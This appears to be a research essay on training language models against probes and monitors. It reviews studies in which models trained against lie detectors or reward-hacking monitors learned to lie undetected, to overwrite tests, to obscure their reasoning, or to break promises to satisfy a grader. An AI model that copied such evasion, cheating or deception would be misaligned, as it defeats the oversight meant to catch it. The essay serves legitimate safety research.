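| Assumed content, such as "intends to move right" | Label, such as "deceptive" |
| Calibration on known movements | Fitting on labelled texts |
| User | Model |
| Sight of the cursor | Training signal that depends on the probe's verdict |
| Learning through practice | Changes to the model's parameters |
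| Untrained neurons | Held-out probes, which play no part in training |
| Drift in the recordings | Changes in the activations after unrelated training |

The comparison depends mostly on whether the model gets feedback on the probe's output. Monkeys learned arbitrary decoders because they could see the cursor or received a reward. If people only read a probe's output and nothing they do with it affects the model's training, the model gets no such feedback. The probe may have been inaccurate from the start, or may become inaccurate as the model changes, but the model cannot have learned to control its output.

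### How a verdict reaches the training

Developers can close the loop directly by including the probe's verdict in training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it processes text, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. A simple version with a probe is

loss = task loss + λ × probe score

where λ sets how much the probe counts. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the loss combines a probe term with one that keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original model. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its outputs, a bad verdict can reduce the reward instead.

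Feedback from a probe can also shape a model indirectly, if developers keep the versions that score well. How much this weakens the probe's evidence depends on how they search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of training recipes produce an honest model, and that a probe passes 90% of honest models and 15% of dishonest ones. A developer who tries unrelated recipes until a model passes has a 60% chance of ending up with an honest one, since 0.18/(0.18 + 0.12) = 0.6.

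Now suppose the developer sticks with one recipe and tests ten small variations of it. The variations don't affect the model's honesty, but each gives the probe another chance to make a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, a dishonest model has an 80% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.85¹⁰). An honest model will almost certainly pass too, so a pass raises the chance of honesty only from 20% to 24%. The search has removed most of the probe's value as evidence, even though the probe's verdicts were never part of the training loss.

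Anthropic recognizes this risk in its 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. The company says it does not train directly against its monitors but sometimes acts on what they detect. When a monitor reveals a problem, developers build a separate, simple test that recreates the problem, and use that test to develop a fix. The training data for the fix come from a third source. This should reduce the pressure considerably, although the monitors still influence which problems Anthropic tries to fix.

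Developers can also close the loop by accident. Anthropic found that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes similar mistakes in the training of several released models. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well it could monitor their reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An overseer therefore has to check the training code as well as the developers' intentions to know whether a model has been under training pressure.

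A monitor can run during training without creating this pressure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for risky training environments that the company modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### What an improved score can mean

If a probe flags fewer answers after a model is trained against it, the model may be lying less, the probe may be catching a smaller share of the lies, or both. Suppose a model lies in 100 of 1,000 answers and the probe catches 90% of the lies, so it flags 90 answers, ignoring false alarms. After training, it flags only 9. The model may now lie 10 times, with the probe still catching 90% of the lies. It may still lie 100 times, with the probe catching 9%. Or it may lie 30 times, with the probe catching 30%.

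Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, wrote in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned ones that are harder to detect (quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*). The proportions matter a great deal in practice, but they cannot be determined from the probe's own score.

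The most direct check is to ask the model questions whose answers the overseer already knows and count the lies independently. This is enough if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it might not, the overseer also needs evidence from inside the model.

Held-out probes can provide some evidence of whether a model has stopped lying or only evades the probe it was trained against, much as untrained neurons helped Hwang and colleagues detect a change of aim. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, are both 2 when the model lies and 0 when it is honest. One probe reads h₁, another reads h₂, and each flags a score of 1 or more. Developers train the model against the first probe only. If the model stops lying, both activations stay at 0. If it keeps lying with h₁ at 0 and h₂ at 2, only the held-out probe catches the lies.

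*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained a small model against one set of probes and tested whether independently trained probes could still detect toxicity.

The check is less informative when both probes give low scores. The model may have become honest, or it may still lie, with the difference between lying and honesty encoded in activations that neither probe reads. Two probes fitted to the same texts may also rely on nearly the same combination of activations and fail together, much as correlated neurons can shift together without a change in the subject's aim.

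An overseer can then fit a new probe to the changed model. If the new probe detects lies that the old ones miss, the information is still present and the old probes no longer track it. But fitting a new probe requires fresh examples of lies, so the overseer must be able to recognize some lies without a probe. If the model lies only where nobody can check, the overseer will have no suitable examples for fitting the new probe.

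### Probes that fail without any pressure

If a probe stops tracking lies, training against it may not be the reason. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two models, froze the probes, and tested them after routine updates to the models. None of the updates penalized the model for a probe's score. Duan measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

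Storing the models' numbers at lower precision reduced the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. AUC fell by that much in 43% of cases after further training with small add-on components called LoRA adapters. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and those that distinguished prompts a model should refuse from similar but harmless ones were the most stable.

Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Duan concludes that the updates usually preserved the information but moved it relative to the old probe's weights. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports substantial losses after models were trained on refusals, but no comparable drop when only their numerical precision was reduced.

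This resembles the drift that makes engineers recalibrate BCI decoders. But drift doesn't always cause trouble. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested frozen probes on one standard update, which turns a base model into one that follows instructions, and found that the probes' false-alarm rate changed by less than a factor of two.

Developers can separate drift from the effect of training pressure by training a second copy of the model in the same way but leaving the probe's output out of the loss. If the frozen probe's accuracy falls as much on this copy, ordinary drift is enough to explain the drop. If its accuracy falls much more on the copy trained against the probe, the pressure is probably responsible.

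### Where users and models differ

BCI users cooperate with the designers. A person with paralysis wants the cursor to go where they intend, and can say when it doesn't. The woman in Sakellaridi and colleagues' experiment made the decoder's label false as a side effect of doing what the experimenters had asked, and she told them her strategy. An overseer who suspects a model of deception cannot rely on the model's account in the same way, because that account may also be deceptive.

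Training a model against a probe rewards low probe scores, even inaccurate ones. A closer human comparison would be someone who earns money for passing a lie detector test. They could pass by telling the truth or by learning to beat the machine, and would probably do whichever was easier. If honesty barely lowers a model's score on its main task, training may make the model more honest. If lying improves that score, training is more likely to preserve the lies and change the activations the probe reads.

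The two kinds of learning also have different limits. Within a session, monkeys mostly reused old activity patterns, perhaps because they lacked a correct signal about how each neuron should change, as Feulner and Clopath's simulation suggested. Training an AI model often provides such a signal. When developers include a linear probe's score in the loss, the training algorithm can calculate whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that score.

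A monkey's failure to learn a decoder in an afternoon is therefore poor evidence that a model could not learn to evade a probe. Developers often restrict training, such as by updating only a LoRA adapter, and this may limit what the model can learn. Reinforcement learning is also somewhat closer to the monkey's situation if the probe's output affects only the reward, because finding which changes help then takes many trials. But even then, training can gradually alter the whole network, over far more trials than a monkey can complete.

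Other differences make the overseer's job easier than the BCI experimenter's. Experimenters record only a tiny fraction of a monkey's neurons, and they cannot return the monkey to its state before practice. Developers can record every activation in a model, keep a copy from before training, and give both versions the same text. They can also change selected activations and see how the output changes, which is much harder to do precisely in a brain.

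Even a complete recording does not show what the recorded activity represents. In the two-neuron example, a user who re-aimed and a user whose neurons had changed had different intentions but produced identical firing rates. Recording every activation in a network would make such ambiguity less likely, because some other part of the network would probably differ. Someone would still have to find that part and work out what it does.

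The most important difference is the purpose. A BCI decoder with a false label can still give its user good control. An overseer uses a deception probe to find out whether a model is being deceptive, so a probe with a false label has failed even if it scores well.

### Neurofeedback for language models

Researchers can also give a model feedback without changing its parameters, by putting its scores in the conversation. This is closer to a monkey's first session with a decoder. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it.

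The experimenters showed a model a series of sentences, many of them about moral or immoral behaviour. Each sentence came with a label, 0 or 1, that depended on the model's activations along one direction. In one task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. In another, it had to write a sentence that would produce a given label. In a third, the experimenters supplied the sentence, and the model had to shift its activations while processing it.

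The models could do all three to some extent and improved with more examples. They did better when the direction had a clear meaning, such as morality, or accounted for much of the variation in their activations. Their control was much weaker when they could not choose the words. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report and control only a small part of their activity, and compare this part to Sadtler and colleagues' intrinsic manifold.

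Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could succeed without any access to its own activations. If the examples labelled 1 are all about kindness, the model can continue the pattern by writing something kind. Even when the experimenters supply the sentence, the model may have been preparing a kind sentence of its own, and its activations could reflect that. The case where the model writes the kind text itself is not very worrying for an overseer, because a probe that reads "moral" when the text is moral is working correctly.

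In Aoki and colleagues' stricter test, a model had to repeat one fixed sentence and raise a score without knowing what the score measured. The experimenters rewarded opposite readings of the same probe in different sessions. Of 120 statistical tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the right direction, but the effects were small and varied between models and topics. In one set of sessions, the probe's output rose even when the scores were random.

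In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) used the ability to rerun a model under identical conditions. Some models moved their scores by up to 24 points on a 100-point scale when they wrote their own sentences. But other models of similar skill could move those scores just as far by writing the sentences for them, so the ability did not seem to depend on a model's access to its own activations.

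In the next experiment, the sentence stayed fixed and only the scores shown to the model changed. Three of the ten models still showed some control, but telling them to raise rather than lower the score changed it by at most about 2 points. In a further test with monitors for deception and five other properties, no model learned to lower the monitors' scores, as evasion would require, though one could raise them slightly.

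Direct instructions have a larger effect. Kowalski and colleagues asked 25 models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated concept. Most could make the concept more detectable in their activations. When told not to think about it, they usually reduced its detectability to about the level seen when it wasn't mentioned, and simple probes then missed it most of the time. This could be a problem for monitors, but the models didn't need the concept to copy the sentence, whereas a deceptive model would have to keep the information it was using to deceive.

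Interventions can test more directly whether models have access to their own states. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used neurofeedback to test whether models could report which belief was dominant in their activations. It also found that altering the activations changed the models' reports. This is preliminary evidence that models monitor their own states, but a model that can report a state may not be able to hide it.

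Because the model's parameters stay fixed, all these experiments test only what a model can do within a conversation. Ji-An and colleagues point out that people and animals who learn to control single neurons usually practise for hours or days, which gives the connections between their neurons time to change. They compare those changes to updates of a model's parameters. If they are right, a model's failure to lower a monitor's score within a conversation is weak evidence of what it could learn if its training used the monitor's verdicts.

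## What happens when AI models are trained against probes and monitors

Training against probes and monitors has made some small models behave better but has taught others only to avoid detection. The outcome seems to depend mainly on how the monitor's verdict is used in training and how predictable its mistakes are.

### Less toxic models that probes could still read

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz had Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without safety training, respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labeled 23% of its responses toxic. They also fitted linear probes that detected toxic responses from the model's activations.

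Wehner and Fritz first used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely. For each of 10,000 comments, the original model wrote five responses. They used a probe to choose the least toxic response as the better answer and the most toxic as the worse one. In a comparison run, they used the text classifier instead. After training, they tested held-out probes and also fitted new probes to the changed model.

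| What chose the pairs | Toxic responses after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, toxicity was easier to detect in the models trained with probes than in the one trained with the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model learning from a probe's choices has an incentive to keep the features that the probe reads. But the probe scored the responses only once, before training began. It never read the changed activations, so the model could not have gained anything by changing them. This would explain why probes still worked after training with probes, but not why they did worse after training with the classifier. That difference could be due to chance, since there was only one run of each kind.

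Their second method did penalize the model for its current activations. They trained it to predict the toxic comments themselves, as a developer might do to teach a model the information in unfiltered text, and added the probe's score to the loss. Toxic responses rose to 35% with the probe's score in the loss and 38% without it. The AUC of the probe used in training was 0.942 when its score was in the loss and 0.974 when it wasn't. New probes fitted after training against the original probe reached 0.973. The model may have learned to evade the original probe slightly, but a new probe could still detect toxicity. Fitting a new probe is easier for toxicity than for lies, because anyone can recognize toxicity in the text.

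### When a lie detector made models honest

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested training that rewarded successful lies. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app, and the facts include an incident in which the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

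They fitted a linear lie detector to 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The simulated labeller gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1, so it ranked lies above truthful answers unless the detector flagged them.

If the detector caught a fraction t of lies at random, the average value of a lie would be

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

A lie is worth less on average than a truthful answer whenever t is above one third. At t = 0.7, a lie would be worth −0.1 on average, so honesty should be clearly the better strategy.

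Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers. The detector tended to miss certain kinds of lies, and the models could find these by trying many answers. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the final model lied in only 8% of test answers.

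Models trained with DPO were much more honest, lying in under 25% of answers at realistic detector accuracies. DPO trains a model on a fixed set of answers, so the model cannot try new lies to see which ones succeed. This is probably why the models did not learn to exploit the detector's weaknesses, although they had the same incentive to lie.

The third influence was how far training allowed the model to change. GRPO maximizes

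reward − β × D_KL

where D_KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell toward zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less.

Meta had already trained these models to be honest, which may have made the honest outcomes easier to reach. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the most capable models would accept a large β, because recent training methods use smaller and smaller values. They expect lie detectors to become more accurate as models grow, but also expect larger models to need fewer examples to discover what a detector misses.

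They could measure the lies without the detector because they knew the facts behind every question. In one of the deceptive models, most lies scored just below the detector's alarm threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of these lies but also caused more false alarms.

### Penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests that checked its code. They penalized answers flagged by a probe or by a larger language model acting as a judge, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. Most runs still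 ended in reward hacking.

To find out why, they built an artificial monitor from the correct labels by flipping a random 10% of them. In this task, working code earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for running at all, and a flag cost 3 points. Cheating therefore earned an average of

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

The model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly, and the monitor wrongly flagged a tenth of its honest attempts, so an honest attempt earned

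0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The model got more reward for honesty than for cheating, and the artificial monitor suppressed cheating better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. By the same calculation, cheating earns more reward than honesty once a monitor's accuracy drops below about 83%. The artificial monitor's accuracy could not drop, because its errors followed no pattern that the model could learn. In three runs with a real judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training.

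Three other judges not used in those runs also became less accurate, by 30 to 34%. They apparently shared some of the first judge's weaknesses, so they would have been poor held-out checks. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have prevented this.

The probes failed in two stages. The model first exploited mistakes that the probe would also have made on the original model's activations. The activations shifted in a way that lowered the score only after cheating had become common. Someone who examined only the finished model would see the shift and could wrongly conclude that it had caused the cheating.

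A probe fitted to examples of cheating from three earlier runs worked much better. When the experimenters repeated those three runs with this probe, the model didn't learn to cheat and its activations didn't shift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe again suppressed cheating, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the ordinary probe. Good behaviour during training therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe still works.

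When the experimenters discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them, the activations no longer shifted to lower the probe's score, presumably because the model learns nothing from a discarded answer. The model could still exploit the probe's existing mistakes. Easier problems reduced reward hacking even without a monitor, from all runs on the hard problems to 60% on the easy ones, probably because the model could earn more reward by solving them.

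Heavier penalties suppressed cheating, but in 40% of runs with the heaviest penalty, which rose with the monitor's score, the model stopped producing useful answers.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In medical conversations, where the loophole rewarded agreement with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, the improved probe and the improved judge both reduced this agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In biography writing, where the model could earn reward by making up facts, the improved judge lowered the fabrication rate by 86 percentage points, while the improved probe lowered it by only 9. The probe caught only about 30% of the fabrications that emerged during training.

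Monitors of written reasoning have had similar problems. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitor to penalize reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. According to Cundy and Gleave, the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Wong and colleagues add that such penalties can fail to stop the cheating, and that penalizing only the final output may also make the reasoning less revealing.

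*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, also from OpenAI) notes that reading models' reasoning has been an effective way to detect misbehaviour but may stop working under different training procedures. Other studies, designed mainly to test whether models can evade monitors, have found that models can learn to do so in test settings.

### Using a frozen copy

If the model can lower a probe's score by changing its own activations, developers could run the probe on a different model. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probe scores as rewards to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The model being trained wrote the text, but the probe read the activations of a frozen copy as it processed that text.

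Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* reports that this reduced hallucinations and that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. The probe could also still detect hallucinations in the trained model's activations. This is useful because it shows that training did not accidentally destroy the information, which the reward did not encourage the model to hide.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a frozen model in the same way to train a generator of practice problems. The reward depends only on the problem's text and the frozen model, so the generator cannot improve its score by shifting its own activations.

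But even when the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, the model being trained can learn to write text that misleads it. Cundy and Gleave also ran their lie detector on the original model's activations, and their models learned to tell lies that it missed. Using a frozen copy therefore does more to preserve the probe's ability to read the trained model than to keep the reward accurate.

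An accurate probe can be a bad reward for other reasons too. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* points out that if a probe gives almost the same score to everything the current model produces, the model has nothing to learn from. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), found that a linear probe could identify a small model's correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward.

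### Probes that only seem to fail

The tests of routine model updates showed that a probe can stop working even when training does not reward evading it. According to Wong and colleagues' summary, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) found that training against a monitor can produce either honesty or concealment. The paper also tested probes after reinforcement learning that had never used them. Their average AUC across four models on unfamiliar kinds of text was 0.376, which is worse than guessing, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026).

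*The Truth Was Never Gone* offers an explanation for some such failures. When a model always answers truthfully, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe fitted only to truthful answers may have learned to detect either one. If the model then lies, a probe that learned to detect the answer it is about to give will be wrong almost every time.

In the paper's experiments, probes fitted only to truthful contexts had an AUC near zero on certain deceptive trials. Probes fitted to a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts reached 1.000 at the model's final layer, even for a model that reward training had taught to answer falsely in every trial of this kind. The model's activations still contained information about the truth, but the first probes had been mislabeled from the start because they detected a property that usually accompanies it. An overseer should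 therefore refit a probe on examples that separate the property of interest from others that usually occur with it.

### Models that side with their grader

In all these experiments, training rewards whatever passes the monitor. A model could learn the general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing it. Such a model would behave exactly like an honest one as long as the grader rewarded honesty.

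Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model on made-up documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They varied both preferences because, if only the grader's had differed, the model might have inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

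They applied this to early and late versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using the tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

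The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents stated that OpenAI's leadership did not want it.

A similar trend appeared even in trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the trend arose only because later versions learned the documents better.

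Training in reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on tasks with exploitable tests. On one choice of coding style, reversing the grader's preference shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the reward-hacking model's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points.

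The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. But the experiment shows why good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence after training against a monitor. Højmark and colleagues count monitors as graders, and a model that tries to satisfy graders may also behave well for a held-out monitor if it can tell what that monitor checks for.

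### The dispute over using interpretability in training

Probes are one of several interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what happens inside a model. Some people want to keep all such tools out of training because, as *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* puts it, optimization pressure on a technique eventually degrades it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on these tools "The Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed a related plan to use interpretability as a test set, an independent check on the finished model.

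Højmark and colleagues cite one such check, in which Anthropic found signs in Claude Opus 4.8's activations that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These signs appeared even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. If developers had trained the model to suppress them, their later absence would have been hard to interpret.

Others want to develop ways of using interpretability in training, including Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, who discussed the company's approach in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Goodfire argues that developers currently train a model, test it and adjust the next attempt without seeing what the model learns from each example. Interpretability could let them choose what the model learns. For example, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang could learn the arithmetic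 without the slang. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this approach, so independent tests would be useful.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the reward-hacking study, takes a more cautious position in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He is unsure whether developers of the most advanced models should use these methods, but thinks researchers should find out. He argues that some goals may be easier to specify from a model's activations than from its behaviour, such as the goal that its good behaviour should not depend on being watched. He also points out that all training optimises an imperfect measure, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on activations.

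A reply in the comments does give a reason. Developers who train only on behaviour can still look for problems in the model's reasoning and then in its activations. But if they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, the problem may just be hidden, and they have nowhere further to look.

Nanda and Goodfire both answer that interpretability includes more than one tool. Goodfire proposes training with tools that need little compute and reserving different, more compute-intensive ones for testing, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations. This is sensible, but Wong and colleagues' judges failed in similar ways, which shows that a different monitor is not necessarily an independent check. Goodfire acknowledges that many current tools share assumptions, which limits their independence, and that its proposed solutions are still hypothetical.

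The two sides also disagree about which methods are most dangerous. Nanda worries most about refitting a probe repeatedly during training, because this could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen, he expects that researchers could probably fit a new one afterwards, as Wehner and Fritz did for toxicity. He is less worried about rewards that depend on a probe than about putting its score directly in the loss. A commenter suspects the opposite, that reinforcement learning would teach a model to evade many probes while a score in the loss would defeat only one. Wong and colleagues have since found that a reward penalty can shift activations, but they did not compare it with a probe in the loss.

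Nanda says he would abandon the approach only if someone showed that it fails at its purpose or breaks a tool that is useful and important for checking models. Evidence of concealment alone would not persuade him. A strong result would be that several unrelated tools could detect a model's lies before training but not afterwards, even though developers used only one of them in training.

The opposite result should carry weight with people who want to keep interpretability out of training. To get it, researchers could train a model against one tool, confirm from known facts that the model had become more honest, then deliberately induce lies and show that unrelated tools still caught them. Without the induced lies, if the unrelated tools detected nothing, researchers couldn't tell whether the model was honest or the tools had stopped working. The result would also have to hold in models much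 more capable than the small ones in most of these experiments.

Until someone obtains such a result, the two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof. One of Nanda's critics fears that companies will adopt any technique that appears to solve reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment. Nanda replies that other researchers could easily run that test, and he considers it a high priority to find out how dangerous these methods are.
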